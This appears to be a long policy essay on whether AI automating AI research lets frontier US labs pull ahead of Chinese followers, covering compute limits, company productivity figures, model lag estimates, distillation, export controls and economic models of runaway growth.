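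Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far researchers can replace experiments. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing compute, for example through better-chosen experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer of the two eventually limits progress. The table shows how much effective research a laboratory would gain from more AI researchers if its compute for experiments stayed fixed and both inputs mattered equally at the start.

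| Increase in AI researchers | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | no gain |
| 100 times | 35 times | 2.0 times | no gain |
| 1,000 times | 330 times | 2.0 times | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. It rose so much that they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other.

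They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. The largest models have grown enormously, and testing whether an idea works in them may require an experiment of similar size. Such experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This measure gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

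So the same 27 observations support both a rapid intelligence explosion and no explosion. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of research compute and assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every company. Epoch later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The calculation works with any fixed share, so Epoch's estimate does not refute either result. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the share changed over the decade.

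In a later article for Epoch, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Whitfill and Ho estimated a high r for language models but called for experimental evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and research labour and compare their progress. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much they would gain from twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

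The limited evidence mostly suggests that compute is scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted work on Astra, its newest type of model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the affected research teams used 59% less compute on Astra, but their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other obstacles.

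Training compute could be an obstacle too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without certain innovations to see which innovations had made training more efficient. By Tadepalli's account, they explained a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on the size of the model. The other innovations deliver their full benefit only when developers also use far more compute. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find many methods that they have too few chips to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues explain the result less pessimistically. They say developers found methods suited to ever larger models because those were the models they were building, and with fixed compute they might have looked for different methods.

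### What the companies measured in 2026

Since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more about how AI affects their own research. The largest numbers they report are the least useful for judging the overall speed of that research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that month, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. The typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The estimate of a fourfold gain comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

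The company also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results are useful for comparing models, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a real training run could become.

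Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. This sample favored the models because Anthropic had selected it for poor human choices. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

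In a more ambitious trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not work as well on full-size models, which supports the view that researchers still need large experiments.

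*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a broader estimate. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share of this work that Claude led at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

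The share of the work that Claude leads has risen strikingly fast to 26%, but even if that share took no human time and the rest went on as before, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller because supervision takes time. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

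According to OpenAI's September figures, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work by mid-August. OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at tasks whose outcome it could check. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

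OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for troubleshooting help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks.

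Turning such figures into a single speed-up takes a lot of judgement. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour, and progress also depends on experiments, training compute and data. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disagrees and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would double it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

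It is also uncertain how much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and colleagues attributed 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to algorithms, and the rest to extra compute. But Cunningham and colleagues note that there is little data on how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024.

Better data could change their result. Researchers usually estimate progress in algorithms as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. If recent models used less compute than outsiders think, algorithms must have improved faster. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, but also cite Ho's estimate of tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1, and each point on Epoch's index would need to raise research productivity by only about 7%, so the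 estimated 9% would be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. However, if AI had only doubled productivity over those 16 points instead of quadrupling it, the gain would be a little over 4% per point, which would still be too small.

Public tests show that AI progress has sped up, but they don't prove that AI is causing it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. AI did very little AI research when this acceleration began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating.

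### Whether followers speed up as much

The company figures are good evidence that AI is accelerating research at two companies near the frontier, but none of them compares a leader with a follower. Each company measures itself by its own methods, and there is no equivalent series from DeepSeek or another Chinese laboratory. Showing that the acceleration is lengthening the two companies' lead would require evidence that a follower gets a smaller speed-up when it reaches the same level of capability.

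If AI that does AI research widens the gap, the most likely reason is that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips. If Parrack is right that extra compute might make a leading American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one's, and the two started level, the American one would achieve in 12 months what took the other almost 23, giving it a lead of about 11 months. This calculation doesn't assume that AI improves itself. If self-improvement sped up both laboratories so that the American one made the same progress in one month, its lead would be only 27 days, although the difference in capability at that moment would be just as large.

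If the compute objection is right, a shortage of compute for experiments would make a sudden intelligence explosion less likely, but it would also make it harder for a follower with fewer chips to keep up. Anthropic expects that if AI systems completely took over their own development, the pace would depend on compute and on discovering more efficient ways to use it. In that case, an advantage in chips would lead fairly directly to faster research. The leader could increase its advantage by keeping its innovations secret, although a follower could offset it by copying them.

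The gap might also widen only in certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, in the near term, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. Improving algorithms is such work, so AI could get much better at it without improving as much at tasks that depend on scarce data or slow feedback. They warn that relatively small differences in technical skill between model providers could still lead to large differences in power. But a developer could be far ahead in writing software and only slightly ahead in running a factory or planning a military campaign.

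## How quickly followers catch up

If AI were speeding up the leaders' research more than their followers', the followers would take longer to reach each new level of capability. In most comparisons by outside testers since 2023, Chinese and open-weight models have been three to eight months behind the best American ones, and that lag has neither closed nor clearly grown.

### How to date a lag

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over several years. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December,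 so the lag had grown to 93 days.

A lag therefore depends on the day it is measured. It drops when the follower releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. It also covers only scores the follower has already reached. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model (one whose developer sells access but keeps the weights), scored 368. Nobody could know yet how long an open-weight model would take to reach 368.

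Release dates can also hide part of the leader's advantage. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If "holding time" is the period between finishing a model and releasing it, then

time lead = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the public lag is three months, and the leader holds its models for three months before release and the follower for one, the real lead is five months.

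Governments can delay public access to a leading model. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, but a US export-control order suspended access until 1 July. In August the White House showed the largest laboratories a voluntary framework that would give officials 30 days to test a model before its public release. A review of that length would shorten the gap between the leader's public release and a follower's by up to a month, even if the follower worked no faster.

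### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8% below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, which the same firm uses to compare new releases, it scores 28% lower, with 47 points against 65, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The two indexes use different tests and scales.

Many reports that China has caught up rely on percentages like these. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report put the American lead in March at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A difference of 3% in score could still take months to make up, so a small percentage doesn't show that a lead is short.

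Who chooses the tests also matters. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

Two government institutes, one British and one American, then tested the model's hacking skills and found it "significantly below" the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

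- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.
- In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained the power to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there, read the institutes' results as a lag of about six months, though the institutes did not convert them into months. He estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall. No one can date the lag on the second test until a Chinese model succeeds at it.

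AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the lag in months for an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2. On short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it only matched one released almost seven months before it. This was an improvement on the lags of six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, a later version, is also six to seven months behind.

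A follower's model can be less capable but cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A buyer with a fixed budget could therefore get about 45 times as much of this work from DeepSeek's model. This price advantage isn't permanent. 虎嗅网 reports that by early December, the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 points on the Intelligence Index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

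### The lag since 2023

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap between Chinese and US AI scores narrowed sharply at first. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, gives approximate values read off Epoch AI's chart. China was about 26 points behind in September 2023 and only three points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The gap then widened to nine points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was five points behind Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, nine points is nearly eight months of progress, and five points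 is a little over four months.

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones increasingly means comparing China with the United States. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases. The 2023 releases came from Meta, which is American, and Mistral, which is French. Nine of the ten releases from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag behind closed models at release |
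|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Raschka's figures, shown in the table, have no clear trend, and the early ones are disputable. SemiAnalysis judged that open models did not close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023, until the release of Llama 3.1. On that view, Llama was more than a year behind rather than 71 days.

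Epoch AI's estimate of the average open-weight lag has changed little, from three months in October 2025 to four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the leading closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can.

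Mozilla also finds that task length has been doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the trend of 2023 and 2024 pointed to China overtaking the United States during 2025, and the gap widened instead. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

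### How followers learn from leaders

The lag could be stable because Chinese laboratories make their own progress at the American pace, or because they keep copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the mix of the two matters more than the lag, because the mix determines whether China would keep advancing if the United States slowed down.

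**Published ideas.** American laboratories still seem to borrow from DeepSeek, as Schmidt described in 2025. DeepSeek has explained in detail how it reduced the memory a model needs for long conversations. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, 2026), an anonymous blog post, calculates that DeepSeek's latest model needs 437 times less of this memory than its first. The post also says that American laboratories have adopted the method, which is plausible but hard to check.

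People who change employers or return to China take unpublished knowledge with them. Some of the most useful knowledge may be about what failed, because it lets the new employer avoid using scarce compute to repeat the same experiments. This transfer is very hard to measure because it leaves no record comparable to a download or a customer account.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can take millions of questions. SCSP reports that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. McGuire says that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude.

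These are mostly accusations by a competitor, and they don't show how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba and only 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet Moonshot had the best Chinese model in July. The counts cover different periods and only one American company's models, so they may omit much of the copying. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't distinguish copied ability from genuine Chinese engineering.

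Distillation also has limits. McGuire says it reproduces only part of the training process. A laboratory that relied on distillation alone would always be somewhat behind, because it can't start until it has access to the leader's model and then has to collect answers, train and test. American companies can lengthen the delay by closing suspicious accounts or hiding their models' reasoning.

A follower that stole the weights of the leader's newest AI model would close the gap immediately. Unlike distillation, theft could also give it models that the leader has never released. The follower would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and would fall behind again when the leader finished its next one.

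*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Chinese labs have less to gain from building on American ones, because the best American open-weight model in December was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Followers also buy access to what they lack. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to a White House statement that McGuire cites. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms help supply the data that Chinese developers train on. tilmanr and Schaeffer also mention purchases of training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models.

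### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has pointed out that followers could also use bought access to benefit from a leader's self-improving AI. Suppose a leader uses its first model to help build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower can use the third model to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first three. Each release by the leader would then give its rivals a better research tool.

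But the leader can use the third model too, and probably did so for months before selling it. By then, the leader should be well on the way to the fourth. Whitfill's argument is therefore a better explanation of how a follower with little money could stay close than of how one could overtake the leader.

The main reply is that leaders can keep their best models for their own researchers and sell weaker or more specialised ones. They can also limit how much each customer uses, which could be effective because automated research requires an enormous amount of use. 虎嗅网 reports that by October, AI agents did 5.7 working days of work for each OpenAI researcher every day, up from half a day in May. In the teams that train models, they did eight. A Chinese laboratory that wanted as much help from an American model would have to pay the market price and hide the activity behind many accounts.

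But a company that keeps its best models private gives up income to its competitors, as Kokotajlo's hoarding project would. As long as several American companies compete closely, followers will probably be able to rent models near the frontier. Their access would be much less secure if one company pulled far ahead or if the government restricted releases.

### Chips and export controls

The biggest disadvantage for Chinese laboratories is that they have less compute. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is five times as much as the AI team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which would have the equivalent of 50,000 at most.

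This is roughly what Dario Amodei expected export controls to do. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that the controls were never likely to stop a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but could stop it from getting a million. At the time, DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 older and weaker chips.

The controls have lengthened the lag less than the difference in compute might suggest. The best Chinese models are months behind, not years, even with a thirty-sixth of the leaders' compute. Efficient engineering, distillation and rented chips have presumably made up much of the difference. McGuire thinks China has become more dependent on American technology in the process. He therefore wants the United States to cut off China's compute, since the parts of training that a laboratory can't copy need chips most.

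Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he worried less about rented chips than about chips that Chinese companies owned, because a government can cut off rented ones instantly.

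The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That could increase its average lag behind the frontier. Suppose each major model is three months behind when it comes out. If Moonshot releases one every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine.

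Other Chinese laboratories would release models in between, so the country's lag would grow less than Moonshot's unless they all lost access together. But a laboratory with less compute might be more than three months behind on the day of release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be serious but within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023.

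Closed laboratories may also gain an advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these laboratories could train models directly on user feedback. A developer whose customers run its model on their own computers sees much less of that feedback.

### What Chinese developers expect from self-improvement

Chinese laboratories are trying to automate AI research too. In March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Luo said developers could already see an "implementable and actionable path" to it, Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. But other leading Chinese companies are only beginning to raise the subject, according to Chow.

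The Chinese commentator whose article 虎嗅网 republished in early December is more worried. The commentator writes that automated research and abundant compute now make the American lead compound, while Chinese laboratories are losing the Nvidia chips and distillation they relied on to catch up. The commentator still hopes that this pressure will force the laboratories to develop better algorithms and use Chinese chips more efficiently, as earlier restrictions did in other industries.

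### Whether the gap began to widen in late 2026

The Intelligence Index is the best evidence for the commentator's worry. Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model at the start of September. By early December, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, and American companies held all top ten places.

Part of that change came from a new version of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. On this version, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind. It gives more weight to tests with unpublished questions or answers, which developers can't train on, and to long tasks that a model has to complete by itself. In a test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. DeepSeek's model isn't the strongest in China, so this comparison exaggerates the national gap.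 But if Chinese models are weakest at research, they will give their developers less help in building the next ones.

The gap grew from 12 points to 18 on the same version of the index, so the change of test can't explain the increase. In little more than a month, the best American score rose from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose by one point. At the American pace, 18 points is about three and a half months of progress, which is close to Raschka's lag of 93 days. The capability gap may therefore have grown mainly because the frontier was moving faster, while the time lead stayed about the same.

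The timing of releases could also explain the wider gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November, and Chinese laboratories had little time to respond. The new chip rule is an unlikely cause, because developers must have done most of the training for their early December models before it took effect. If timing is the cause, the gap should narrow again with the next major Chinese releases, as it did when Kimi K3 came out in July.

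## Whether growth turns an early lead into permanent economic dominance

Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output, and AI raises its growth rate to 30% a year while the rest of the world keeps growing at 3%. Each year its output rises by 26% relative to everyone else's (1.30/1.03 = 1.26), so after about 14 years it produces 90% of the total. But if the others match its growth rate after one year, its share stays at about 30%.

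| Years until the others grow as fast | Share at which the country stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 14 | 90% |

How long the growth advantage lasts therefore matters more than how large it is at any one time. Even if the country doubled its output in the first year, it would end up with only 39% of world output if other countries then matched its growth rate. To reach 90% within a year, it would have to multiply its output almost 28-fold. A short lead in AI can bring economic dominance only if the leader's growth becomes that fast, or if something keeps followers from matching it for many years.

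### A model of leads that feed themselves

Tobias Sytsma looks for such an obstacle in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026). A country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer contest it. Such a country might still be unable or unwilling to coerce anyone.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single good using capital, human workers and AI that can fully replace those workers. Four gaps separate them:

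- Δx, the technology gap: how much more productive the leader's AI is.
- Δz, the deployment gap: how much more widely the leader has put AI to work.
- Δh, the hardware gap: how many more chips, data centres and power supplies the leader has for running AI.
- Δκ, the capital gap: how much more the leader has of other machines and buildings.

The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Together they determine the gap in income per person, with α, capital's share of income, set at 0.3:

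Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Three equations describe how fast the gaps change each year:

change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The leader's head start consists of φ, ξ and ψ, which fade after a set number of months. Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means imitation narrows the gap (at −0.14, it halves in five years), and a positive λ means the gap widens on its own. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. τ limits deployment when a country wants to run more AI than its hardware allows.

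Capital can adjust quickly or slowly. In the fast version, investors immediately supply whatever capital the leader's higher productivity justifies. In the slow version, the capital gap moves 7–12% of the way towards the income gap each year.

### When a lead grows instead of fading

If hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if λx + λz is below zero and λxλz is greater than βρ. In the second condition, λxλz represents the forces that erode the lead, and βρ represents the feedback loop between technology and deployment. If both λs are −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it, and λxλz is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because βρ is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, because βρ is 0.09.

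Combining plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow capital gives four cases.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | The lead grows if λx + λz > 0 or βρ > λxλz | The lead grows if λx + λh + μ > 0 or βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The outcome depends on technology, hardware and capital together |

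Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on chips the follower can't afford. For example, if λx is −0.15, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the lead grows whenever β is above 0.45.

In the model, a leader can therefore become dominant in three ways. Its AI can improve itself, which makes λx positive. It can learn from deployment, since wider use produces data that improve its AI, and better AI attracts more use. It can also reinvest its profits in hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. Learning and reinvestment can work even if followers copy the underlying technology fairly freely.

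### What the simulations found

Most of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three to 24 months. The main test was whether the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. If both start with equal incomes, that requires a growth difference of about 26% a year for all 20 years, almost the same as in the opening example.

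| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% of runs | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Half of all runs reached the 100-fold gap. The lead faded in 20–24% of runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In the rest, the lead was still growing after 20 years, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

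A three-month lead appears nearly as good as a two-year lead because, in the equations, any lead, however small, either fades or grows without limit. The head starts are also larger than their length in months suggests. At the top of the range, the leader gains a sevenfold advantage in technology, deployment or hardware in 24 months.

Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Of the other 82, reinvested profits accounted for 80 and learning from deployment for two. According to RAND's shorter account of the work, the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, though some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

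These counts depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew λx from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assumed self-improving AI from the start. Of those, 78% reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the other 1,500 or so. In more than half of those other runs, the lead faded. So the simulations give little support to the idea that profits and learning alone would make a short lead decisive within 20 years.

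The upper limit for λx is also questionable. Sytsma derived it from an estimate of how much faster AI software would improve once AI did the research, then assumed that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. But the estimate is a rate of improvement, and the equation multiplies it by the existing gap, so the leader improves faster as its lead grows. With λx at 0.5, a leader whose technology is 10% better gains about another 5% in a year, and one whose technology is ten times better more than triples its advantage. Whether a bigger lead has that much effect depends on the returns to AI research, which are very uncertain.

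### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and expansion. Under "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how many of the 100-fold gaps each response prevented.

| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
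|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped, especially against self-improving AI. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of those cases if the follower began while the gap was still small. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked almost as well when the follower began a little later.

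It is hard to see how a follower would carry out strong denial, because today the leader is the one restricting chips. Denial is more plausible if the follower controls something the leader needs. RAND suggests that China could gain an economic advantage by deploying AI and building infrastructure faster, even with weaker models. The United States might then be a follower with strong control over the chip supply.

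### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes another way an early lead could become economic dominance. Today a bigger economy doesn't grow faster just because it is bigger. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger.

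Suppose two blocs don't trade and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. One starts with 60% of world output and grows by 6% a year at first, while the other starts with 40% and grows by 4%.

| Years | Growth rate of the larger bloc | Its share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 600% | 98% |

In this example, the smaller bloc is always a little over eight years behind. Its share still collapses, for the same reason that a constant time lead in AI can produce a growing capability gap. If the larger bloc reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, the smaller one would catch up about eight years later.

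Trade makes outgrowing the world harder. If the United States kept 25% of world output, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

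A country that stopped trading would also have to replace everything it imports, including the machines that make chips. Davidson imagines that this might cut its output to a third for a while. The country could make up the loss in under two years if its output doubled every year or faster, though it might prefer to reduce trade gradually.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the technology would spread to other countries. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the robots they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies and citizens richer. Davidson thinks it might do so to keep authoritarian countries behind, or if a small group had seized power.

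A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects less diffusion, because an AI project with no human staff has nobody for a spy to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", provided the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. But a small country with a visible chance of dominating the world could hardly count on other countries to hold back.

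Forethought also describes how a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Followers could copy the leader's technology and still lack the energy to use it on the same scale. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of that energy, which would preserve its advantage without increasing it.

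In the same essay, Davidson considers whether a company could do this alone. Suppose it had nine months before a rival matched its AI, and began with $1 trillion of factories and machines. To overtake the $400 trillion everyone else owns, it would have to double its capital every month. He thinks this is unlikely but not absurd.

### How fast factories could build factories

All of this requires physical production to grow much faster than it ever has. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how this might happen. At first, AI would direct human workers and reorganise firms, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Much later, very small machines might build almost anything.

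They estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. American manufacturing produces goods worth roughly half its physical capital each year, so if all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in two years. Better management by AI could shorten this, and the doubling time would fall further as robots became cheaper to make. It might eventually reach days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that robots could double within months even if only their own earnings paid for new ones.

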